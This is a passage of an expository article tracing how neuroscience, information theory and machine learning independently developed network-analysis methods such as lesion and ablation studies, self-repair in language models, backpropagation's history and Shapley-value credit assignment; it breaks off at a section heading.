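# Parallel reinvention of neural network analysis methods in neuroscience, information theory and machine learning

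## Three research communities and how to tell a reinvention from a borrowing

Neural network analysis is the study of what a network of simple connected elements has learned and how it produces its behaviour. The network may be an animal's brain, a small computer model built to test a theory, or one of the large systems behind current AI products. Neuroscientists, information theorists and machine learning researchers have all developed methods for this, and several of the methods were published more than once, often decades apart and under different names. These include removing part of a network to see what fails, dividing credit among its parts, swapping activity from one run into another, reading variables out of activity, measuring information in bits, comparing two networks, and breaking activity down into a few entries from a large dictionary. Later researchers sometimes borrowed a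 method and cited its source, but when they cited no earlier work, other evidence is needed to establish whether they knew of it.

### What a network is and why reading one is hard

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness values of a photograph into a score for each animal the photograph could show. The network consists of units joined by weighted connections. A *unit* is an element that produces a number, either an artificial neuron or a larger component such as a filter in an image network or an attention head in a language model. In a brain, a unit is a neuron or a region. A unit's *activation* is the number it produces for a given input, and a *representation* is the pattern of activations across many units for that input.

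The arithmetic inside a unit is short. In the networks of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, unit *j* adds up the activations $y_i$ of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight $w_{ji}$ of the connection, and passes the total $x_j$ through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

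A constant called the bias, added to the total, raises or lowers the point at which the unit switches on.

Training sets the weights automatically, starting from small random values and adjusting them over many passes through a set of examples to reduce the error at the output. The examples specify what the output units should produce, but not what the *hidden* units, those between input and output, should respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it this way: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

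A patient person can still work out how a very small network does its task. Rumelhart and colleagues trained one to report whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. It had two hidden units, and training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. The finished network can be explained completely. The weights from mirror-image positions into each hidden unit were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row cancelled to zero, the hidden units stayed off, and the output unit came on. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-rows its own total that only its mirror image could cancel.

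The approach stops working as networks grow. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that began the current period of deep learning, has 60 million parameters (weights and biases) in eight layers (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*), and its successors are often much larger. Researchers can inspect every parameter, but this doesn't tell them which ones matter for a given behaviour or what they jointly compute. The methods of network analysis are attempts to find that out.

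### Who studies networks

Neuroscientists have the oldest tradition. They record the activity of neurons while an animal sees or does something, and they study what changes when part of the brain is damaged or silenced. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places in the field of view, and for decades afterwards much of the field looked for the stimulus that makes a given neuron fire most. The main constraint on this work is limited access to the brain. Barrett and colleagues report that by 2018 experimenters could record hundreds of neurons at once but still had difficulty silencing a single chosen neuron. Even the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, does not show which connections excite and which inhibit. Someone studying an artificial network has all the activations, all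 the weights and the full training history. Methods designed for partial recordings therefore do not always carry over unchanged, so some separate development was to be expected.

The connectionists were psychologists and computer scientists who, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, built small networks as models of thinking and learning. Knight, writing at the time, says these networks shared many very simple processing elements, weighted connections that hold the network's knowledge, and an emphasis on learning internal representations automatically. The connectionists took inspiration from the brain but did not claim to copy it, and Rumelhart and colleagues stated that their learning procedure was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Because the connectionists were interested in internal representations, they examined the ones their networks learned. One network in Rumelhart and colleagues'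 1986 paper learned the relations in two family trees, one English and one Italian, from 100 of the 104 possible facts, and got the remaining four right. In its weights, the researchers found one hidden unit that separated English from Italian people, another that encoded a person's generation, and another that encoded the branch of the family. The input gave each person a separate unit and did not explicitly encode any of these features.

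In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) call that paper arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study, though nobody used that label at the time. They write that through the 1990s researchers kept networks small, pruned them until a person could read them, or wrote programs that extracted rules from them. By their account, this tradition died out as networks grew, because the extracted rules became so numerous that they were no easier to follow than the network.

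Information theory began as the mathematics of communication, but its measures apply to any variables that depend on one another. Its practitioners ask how much knowing one part of a system reduces uncertainty about another, and how much of that information several parts share or provide only in combination. Some of those who applied these questions to neural networks came from artificial life, a field that builds simulated creatures and often tunes their networks by a search that imitates natural selection. Candadai (2021), in *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, points out that researchers can fully observe a simulated brain, body and environment, and can remove or stimulate any part. They also know the true answer, so they can use a model to check the measures themselves. In Candadai's example, an existing measure of information flow recovered 36% of the true connections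 in a simulated network with known wiring, and an extended version recovered 73%.

Machine learning researchers came to the problem from engineering. Mueller and colleagues observe that after 2012 the field moved from models built for each study to shared, large pre-trained models, which were more capable and more opaque. Vision researchers visualized what the filters in image networks respond to. Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers in natural language processing published many studies of which grammatical facts can be recovered from a language model's activations. Another group formed around the online journal *Distill* and its 2020 "Circuits" articles, in which researchers tried to reverse-engineer image networks piece by piece. Their programme became known as *mechanistic interpretability*, and many people joined it out of concern for AI safety. Barez and colleagues write that the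 language and vision studies addressed related questions, sometimes with similar techniques, but were often treated as separate lines of research until they increasingly converged under the new name. Despite the shared name, the language-processing researchers and the safety-minded newcomers remain divided.

### Merton on multiple discovery

The American sociologist Robert Merton thought it normal in science for some of the groups facing the same problem to reach the same solution. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he distinguished discoveries made once (singletons) from those that several people make independently (multiples), and thought the singletons were the ones that needed explaining. He wrote that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Henry Cavendish, for example, left many findings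 that remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would also have made if they had not stopped working towards it once the first result was known.

Merton explains this reasoning more fully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Multiple discoveries, or "multiples", include cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats what somebody else found years earlier, which is the pattern most relevant to network analysis. Merton cited a list of about 150 multiples that two sociologists had compiled in 1922. He also noted that the theory of multiples was itself a multiple, since many people had come upon it, including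 Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

Lists like these show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathers evidence that it is uncommon. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% per project. A near-complete database of protein structures gives 2.9%, and the figure for American patents is around 0.02%. If a dropped idea has a 2–3% chance each year of occurring to someone else, probably nobody will publish it within twenty years. When the First World War cut scientists on the two sides off from each other, citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%, and the two groups drifted towards different topics instead of duplicating each other's work.

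Merton's rule is therefore too strong as a general statement, though it is hard to refute because a forestalled discovery leaves no trace. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. That fits Merton's condition about attention turning to a shared problem, and making sense of a network's activity is such a problem. Reinvention is thus reasonable to suspect in any particular case, but this reasoning does not establish that it happened.

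The most famous multiple in the field is backpropagation, the procedure that trains nearly all modern networks. To reduce the error *E*, training must know how *E* would respond to a small change in each weight. Changing the weights one at a time and rerunning the network would take a run per weight, hopeless with millions of them. Backpropagation obtains all the answers from one forward and one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer:

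$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, y_i, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ji}$$

The first equation gives the answer for each weight. The second carries the calculation down to the layer below, where it starts again.

Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation in 1986 as a new learning procedure. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) traces its earlier history. By the early 1960s, control theorists, who work out how to steer systems such as aircraft, were applying the chain rule backwards through many-stage systems. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient general version in a 1970 master's thesis, without reference to neural networks; according to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019), the purpose was to estimate an algorithm's rounding error. Paul Werbos described an application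 to neural networks in 1981. Liu, in *backstory of backpropagation*, adds that Werbos had worked the method out in 1971 and spent about a decade failing to get it published, and that Linnainmaa's thesis was in Finnish and never appeared in print. Liu credits Linnainmaa with "priority but no paternity", meaning that he was first but did not influence later neural network researchers.

### Four questions and three verdicts

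Backpropagation also shows what one has to ask before calling anything a reinvention.

Two versions of a method may share a formula or procedure, or only an idea, or only a name. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, judge backpropagation essentially equivalent to a special case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, a general technique for computing derivatives of computer programs. Control theorists call the same thing the adjoint method. Because the formula is the same but the names differ, a literature search for one name can miss work published under the others. Other methods share an idea but little of their procedure. Neuroscientists show an animal many images to find the one that excites a neuron most, while machine learning researchers use derivatives to synthesise such an image for an artificial unit. Shared names can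 also mislead. Mueller and colleagues point out that "mechanism" means a causal chain from cause to effect in the literature on causality, but mechanistic interpretability researchers do not hold to that definition.

The line between reinvention and borrowing is not always sharp. Liu holds that control theorists of the 1950s needed only a slight generalisation to reach backpropagation, and one could date its invention to 1960 or 1970 depending on how important one considers that generalisation.

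The time between two publications can help distinguish a reinvention from a borrowing. Sixteen years separate Linnainmaa's thesis from the 1986 paper. A gap of months would suggest parallel work on a problem that researchers had become ready to solve, whereas a gap of decades gives news of the first version time to spread, by routes that may leave no record.

One way to tell a reinvention from a borrowing is to check what the later work cites. The 1986 paper has four references: Frank Rosenblatt's book on an earlier kind of network, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critique of it, a 1985 paper by Yann Le Cun, and a longer chapter by the same three authors. It does not cite Linnainmaa, Werbos or the control theorists, but its text credits Le Cun and David Parker with discovering variants independently.

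Testimony about what researchers knew can help identify a reinvention, and for backpropagation some exists. In 2020, after Schmidhuber had publicly criticised a prize awarded to Geoffrey Hinton, Hinton replied that David Rumelhart had invented the method independently, long after people in other fields. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reprints the statement, including the admission that "when we first published we did not know the history". Hinton was recalling events from 34 years earlier during a dispute, and he had an interest in claiming ignorance because it excuses the missing citations. But he also gave up any claim to the invention in the same statement, and the original paper credits Le Cun and Parker, which suggests that he and his coauthors named the rival inventors they had heard of. Baydin and colleagues provide some background support, writing that until very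 recently the fields of machine learning and automatic differentiation had "largely been unaware of each other".

The answers sort cases into three kinds:

- A *borrowing* is a later work that uses an earlier method and cites it.
- An *uncited precedent* is an earlier work that contains the method and that the later work does not cite. Whether the later authors knew of it is open.
- An *independent reinvention* is an uncited precedent for which there is positive evidence that the later authors did not know the earlier work.

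The 1986 paper counts as an independent reinvention only because of Hinton's testimony. Without it, we would know only that the paper didn't cite a precedent.

Authors may leave out earlier work for many reasons besides not knowing about it. A letter to *Nature* has little room for references. Authors may regard a technique as common property that needs no citation, or may have picked it up from a colleague or a piece of software without learning where it came from. They may cite the source in a longer companion paper, or prefer not to share the credit. The reference list alone does not show which reason applies. If the earlier work is an unpublished thesis in Finnish, they very likely didn't know about it, but this is weaker evidence than a statement from them, an acknowledgement in a later paper, or correspondence from the time. Without such evidence, we can only call the earlier work an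 "uncited precedent", which is not an accusation.

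## Removing parts of a network: brain lesions and ablation

The oldest way to find out what a part of the brain does is to study people who have lost it. Neurologists call such damage a lesion. Machine learning researchers deliberately remove parts of artificial networks and call this ablation. Researchers in both fields infer that if a behaviour fails when a part is gone, it depended on that part. Both groups found the same problem with this inference, which is that the rest of the network may behave differently after the loss.

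### Inference from brain damage

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost nearly all speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. A single case like this is hard to interpret. Speech may depend on that region in particular, or it may be so demanding that damage almost anywhere would impair it before easier abilities.

Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a *double dissociation*. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) define this in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* as a case where damage to region *i* impairs behaviour *X* but not *Y*, while damage to region *j* impairs *Y* but not *X*. Difficulty alone cannot produce this pattern, because *X* would have to be both harder and easier than *Y*. Neuropsychologists therefore usually conclude that *i* and *j* make separate contributions.

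That conclusion assumes that damage affects only the damaged region, but it often affects others too. In *diaschisis*, local damage changes how distant regions work, including regions with no direct connection to the damaged site. Fakhar and Hilgetag also describe the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first one abolished. In James Sprague's experiments on cats in the 1960s, removing visual cortex on one side left the animals unresponsive to half of what was in front of them, and damaging a midbrain structure on the other side brought the responses back. From the first operation alone, a researcher would have concluded that the behaviour required the missing cortex.

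Single lesions can also hide a structure's contribution. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, gives the example of rapid eye movements. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. An animal that permanently loses one has trouble only for a while, but losing both causes lasting trouble. Lesions made one at a time would suggest that neither structure matters much.

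### Lesions in a small trained network

Connectionist models gave neuropsychologists networks they could damage precisely and repeatedly. The best-known early use of this method was to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Its defining symptom is the semantic error, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Patients also confuse words that look alike and read concrete words better than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, wrote that little was understood about why such varied symptoms occur together in virtually all known patients.

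Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, tested whether a single damaged network could produce the combination. They trained a network to turn the spellings of 40 short words into patterns of semantic features. Some of its connections formed loops, so its activity settled over several steps into the nearest meaning it had learned, called an attractor. They then damaged the network by cutting connections, removing units or adding noise to the weights, and recorded which word's meaning the output most resembled.

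The damaged network made semantic errors, visual errors and many errors that were both. After severe damage, its output often still identified the right category when it no longer identified the right word. The error pattern of deep dyslexia appeared after damage to virtually any part of the network, and even lesions near the output, on the semantic side, sometimes caused purely visual errors. A clinician who inferred a separate damaged component from each type of error would have been wrong about this network. Later simulations produced the same mixture of errors in a network without loops, so the settling process can't be essential to it.

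Shallice, a neuropsychologist, and Hinton, who had co-written the 1986 backpropagation paper, borrowed the lesion method from neuropsychology and applied it to a network to explain patients' impairments.

### Lesioning every transistor in a microprocessor

Nobody knows the true function of each part of a brain, so neuroscientists cannot easily check the conclusions of lesion studies. They can check the method on a computer chip, because the function of its parts is known. This idea first circulated as a thought experiment. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a 2014 essay, imagines a neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that the computers that show no picture all have damage to the video card, and the essay asks whether anyone now understands how the computer works.

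Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a much more thorough version. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 switching transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the processor's "behaviours". They lesioned one transistor at a time and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game.

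| Effect of lesioning the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

No transistor in the chip is specialised for *Donkey Kong*, although 186 transistors each stopped a single game when removed. These transistors look like the result of a successful lesion study, and any two that stop different games form a double dissociation. But they make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program may use, and Jonas and Kording called their own finding "grossly misleading". They thought they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, which is also very hard to arrange in an animal.

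The study provides limited evidence about lesions in general. A chip has much less redundancy than a brain, and the study "lesioned" a transistor by forcing it permanently on, which is more like jamming a switch than removing it. A different kind of damage might have given different counts, but the chip would still have had no transistor specific to *Donkey Kong*.

Fakhar and Hilgetag studied the problem in a small artificial network they had evolved to play *Space Invaders*. Removing one neuron and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut. The remaining weights were fixed, so relearning could not explain the difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag concluded that researchers need to lesion several units at once, and they used the Shapley value to divide credit for the network's performance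 among the units.

### Pruning and the importance of a weight

Engineers removed parts of networks for more practical reasons. A smaller network needs less computation and often performs better on new examples. To prune well, they had to measure how much each part mattered.

Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky proposed one in *Skeletonization* (1988), an early pruning method that Mueller and colleagues include in their history. Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of unit *i* as the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit:

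$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

This is exactly what an ablation study measures. Computing it directly takes a separate run through the data for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky estimated it. They multiplied each unit's output by a strength $\alpha_i$, which is 1 when the unit is in place and 0 when it is gone, and used backpropagation to find how fast the error changes as the strength begins to fall from 1:

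$$\rho_i \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla applied the idea to single weights in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989). They started from the standard approximation for how the error *E* responds to small changes $\delta w$ in the weights:

$$\delta E \approx \sum_k g_k\,\delta w_k + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k h_{kk}\,\delta w_k^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \neq l} h_{kl}\,\delta w_k\,\delta w_l$$

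Here $g_k$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight *k*, and the *h* terms are second derivatives, which measure how sharply the error curves. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum drops out. LeCun and his coauthors also ignored the third sum, because computing it for every pair of weights was too expensive. Deleting a weight changes it by $-w_k$, which leaves the weight's importance, or saliency:

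$$s_k = \frac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

Under this formula, the smallest weight is not always the best one to delete. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, whereas a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5. The missing third sum matters for interpretation as well as accuracy because it describes how weights interact. For example, a network may be able to lose either of two weights but not both, as with the two eye-movement structures.

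### Selective units and important units

Pruning researchers wanted to know which parts a network could spare. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether the units that look meaningful are the ones a network needs. Both neuroscientists and machine learning researchers had paid a great deal of attention to highly selective units, such as an artificial neuron that responds mainly to cats. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience, where $\mu_{max}$ is a unit's average activation for its preferred class of image and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the other classes:

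$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity index of 0.8. They then silenced units and recorded the damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from losing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though almost all of this relationship came from the early layers. Using mutual information instead of the index gave similar results.

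In the same experiments, as the researchers removed more units, networks that had memorised images with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned real patterns.

Later tests of the finding about selectivity have given mixed results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that another group confirmed it for single units but found that selectivity seemed to help when they removed many units cumulatively. Redundancy would explain the difference, since removing a selective unit does little harm while a near-duplicate remains. In another study, ablating units that responded strongly to particular orientations did more harm than ablating less selective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that ablation silences a unit in a network trained with that unit present, so it cannot show whether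 the network needed to develop selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos studied that question by penalising selectivity during training, and in follow-up work the less selective networks performed better on corrupted images.

The 2018 paper credits neuroscientists for the selectivity index and cites three recent pruning papers, so much of its method is borrowed. It does not cite the earlier precedents of Hinton and Shallice, *Skeletonization* or *Optimal Brain Damage*. Matthew Botvinick, the last author, probably knew of such work, because in 2004 he and David Plaut had published a connectionist model of everyday actions and damaged it to imitate the errors of patients. By 2018 ablation was probably familiar enough that citing its origins seemed unnecessary.

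### What to put in the unit's place

A surgeon can take tissue out. In an artificial network the later layers still expect a number from every unit, so "removing" a unit means choosing a substitute for its activation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, list four choices:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average over many inputs.
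- *Noise ablation* uses the value the unit takes when random noise disturbs the input.
- *Resample ablation* uses the value the unit takes on a different input drawn from the same source.

In mean ablation, the researcher inserts one average value and measures the effect, whereas in resampling, the researcher inserts many real values in turn and averages the effects. The two procedures can give different answers because networks are not linear. The average may also be a value that the unit never produces. McGrath and colleagues consider resampling the most principled option because every substitute is an activation that occurs naturally, although the results are noisy unless one averages over enough samples. Activation patching also replaces an activation with one from another input, but the researcher picks that input for its particular contrast with the original.

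The choice of replacement value can even reverse a ranking. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their mean hurt the performance of their image networks more than setting them to zero. The units in those networks output exactly zero whenever their total input is negative, so the later layers had probably often received zeros.

In language models, zero tends to be the more disruptive value. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Before converting the final total into a score for every possible next token, the model divides the total by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. If a researcher deletes a part that was adding to the total, the total usually shrinks, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else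 comes out larger.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The enlargement occurred on 90.66% of those tokens with resampling ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been helping. Other heads showed little difference between methods, so researchers can't apply a standard correction and have to check each head.

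### When the rest of the system reacts

Neuroscientists can now silence brain tissue for minutes with drugs or light, and many have treated this as a cleaner form of lesion. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, compared it with permanent damage to the same areas. They studied the motor cortex and learned movements in rats, and the learned courtship song of male zebra finches and Nif, a small region that sends signals to the song-control nucleus HVC. Temporary silencing severely degraded both skills, but after permanent lesions both recovered without treatment.

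Finches can recover their song after permanently losing Nif, so Nif is not essential to it. Otchy and colleagues traced the discrepancy to HVC. The song failed because suddenly losing input from Nif disrupted HVC's own function, an example of diaschisis. After a permanent lesion, HVC and the song recovered in parallel within days, which fits neurons' known tendency to regulate their own level of activity.

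Other neuroscientists did not find the result shocking. Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the work, said in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that people could have suspected such effects at a distance, but nobody had shown them so explicitly. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, said in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) that he was not surprised, because the brain is a dynamic system that operates on several time scales.

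Interpretability researchers found a similar reaction in language models, where it misleads in the opposite direction. The direct effect of a transformer component on the next token's score, or *logit*, is what the component's own output adds to that score. Its total effect, which ablation measures, also includes what later components do in response. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. One would expect the total to be at least as large, because removing a component should also harm the later ones that rely on it.

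"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" tested a language model on 1,209 prompts that asked it to complete a fact, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with outputs from 15 other prompts. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. For the middle layers, this compensation made up for roughly 70% of the loss. The amount of compensation closely tracked the direct effect of the missing layer, which accounted for 92% of the variation at layer 23 of 32.

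The name fits only part of the result. McGrath and colleagues saw later attention layers take over some of the work, but they also saw later MLP layers, the other main type, stop lowering the answer's score. At layer 23, where the relationship was tightest, almost all the compensation came from the MLP layers. Researchers who had earlier seen "backup" heads in the language model GPT-2 suspected dropout, a training technique that silences units at random and so rewards having spares. Dropout can't explain the compensation in this experiment, because DeepMind had trained the model without it.

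Rushing and Nanda looked at single attention heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of every model family tested, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on the next.

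Some of this repair is simple arithmetic. Write *S* for the number by which the normalisation step divides before the ablation, and *S′* for the number afterwards. When the removed head has no later layers to influence,

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the network replaces its contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

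A second mechanism is the MLP reaction that McGrath and colleagues observed. If an early component adds *x* to a score and a later one routinely subtracts 0.7*x*, deleting the first also removes the subtraction, so the score drops by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons at a time, though the neurons varied between prompts.

Silencing Nif in finches made it look more necessary than it was, because the song system had no time to adjust. Ablation in language models produces the opposite error, making an attention head look less important than it was, because the model compensates within a single pass, without learning. The closest match between the two systems is between HVC's return to its normal level of activity and layer normalisation, since both restore a level of activity without replacing what the missing part did.

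These underestimates cause limited problems for someone trying to find the parts of a model that perform a task. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate will rarely hide them. Borderline components are more likely to be missed. To reduce the distortion, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

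Researchers have not settled why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda consider the possibility that the running total is a provisional answer and each layer corrects its remaining errors, so a later head does work that earlier heads left undone. Models do not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic types of head, which counts against this as a general explanation.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, add evidence from models running normally. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. On a scale where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later. Interventions showed that the size of a layer's correction depends on the strength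 of the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which an experimenter would count as self-repair. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, one of the two families without the pattern.

The papers on self-repair cite one another and earlier machine learning work on ablation. McGrath and colleagues mention ablation's "appealing parallels to standard methodologies in neuroscience", but neither they nor Rushing and Nanda cite any study of brain lesions. The work on diaschisis and recovery is therefore an uncited precedent for the general problem, though not for the mechanisms, which are specific to transformers. *The Hydra Effect* does, however, link indirectly to related neuroscience. It cites the 2018 paper by Morcos and colleagues, which cites a 2016 neuroscience paper,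 "Optimal compensation for neuron loss". David Barrett was first author on the 2016 paper and second author on the 2018 paper.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, bring together the results of Otchy and colleagues and of Rushing and Nanda. They conclude that an effect seen after an intervention reflects both the targeted part and how the rest of the network responds. They advise researchers to state in advance which operation a component performs, and to predict which later quantities should change when it is removed and which should not.

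## Sharing out credit among units with the Shapley value

Lesioning one unit at a time is misleading when one unit can stand in for another. Suppose a network succeeds at a task as long as unit A or unit B is intact, while unit C does nothing. Removing any one unit causes no failure, because A or B always remains. A researcher who used single lesions would therefore score all three units at zero, which would leave the network's success unexplained.

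Game theorists had faced the same problem in dividing a group's earnings among members whose usefulness depends on who else is present. Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953. Neuroscientists applied it to lesions in 2004, and machine learning researchers applied it to artificial neurons in 2020 without citing the neuroscientists' work.

### The formula

Let *N* be the set of all *n* units, and let *v*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the units in the set *S* are intact. Imagine that the units join an empty network one at a time, and record how much performance changes when unit *i* joins. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that change over all *n*! orders of joining:

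$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before *i* in the order *R*.

Three units can join in six orders. In the example, whichever of A and B joins first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. A precedes B in three of the orders (ABC, ACB and CAB), so A's value is 3/6, or 1/2. B's is also 1/2, and C's is 0.

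Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four properties, or axioms, that one might want from any such division:

- *Null player:* a unit that never changes performance gets zero.
- *Symmetry:* two units that would add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- *Efficiency:* the values add up to the performance of the whole network.
- *Linearity:* if performance is the sum of two scores, a unit's value is the sum of its values for each score.

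Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with all four properties. Single-lesion scores violate efficiency. In the example, they add up to 0 although the network's performance is 1. If the task instead required both A and B, each unit would score 1, and the total would be 2.

The Shapley values in the second case are again 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The formula gives the same values for two units that back each other up as for two that must work together, so telling the two cases apart takes a further calculation on pairs of units.

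### Multi-perturbation analysis of nervous systems

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) argued that studying even simple neuronal systems requires lesions in several places at once. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA). In MSA, the parts of a network are the players, and each combination of lesions gives one value of *v*(*S*). The paper tested MSA on a model of the circuit that controls a lamprey's swimming and on experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling.

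The Shapley value is hard to compute for many parts because the number of combinations doubles with every added part. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) trained a statistical predictor on the lesions that experimenters had made and used it to estimate the results of the rest. They reanalysed an older study of how the worm *C. elegans* finds food by smell and taste, in which experimenters had used lasers to destroy various combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. The study covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations. On combinations left out of its training, the predictor explained 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical.

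One pair of neurons, ASE, ranked as the most important for all four chemicals, as the original experimenters had concluded. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms did better without it. That fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances. Kaufman and colleagues expected the predictor's errors to cancel out when averaged, but this holds only if the errors aren't systematically too high or too low.

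### Stroke patients and a known right answer

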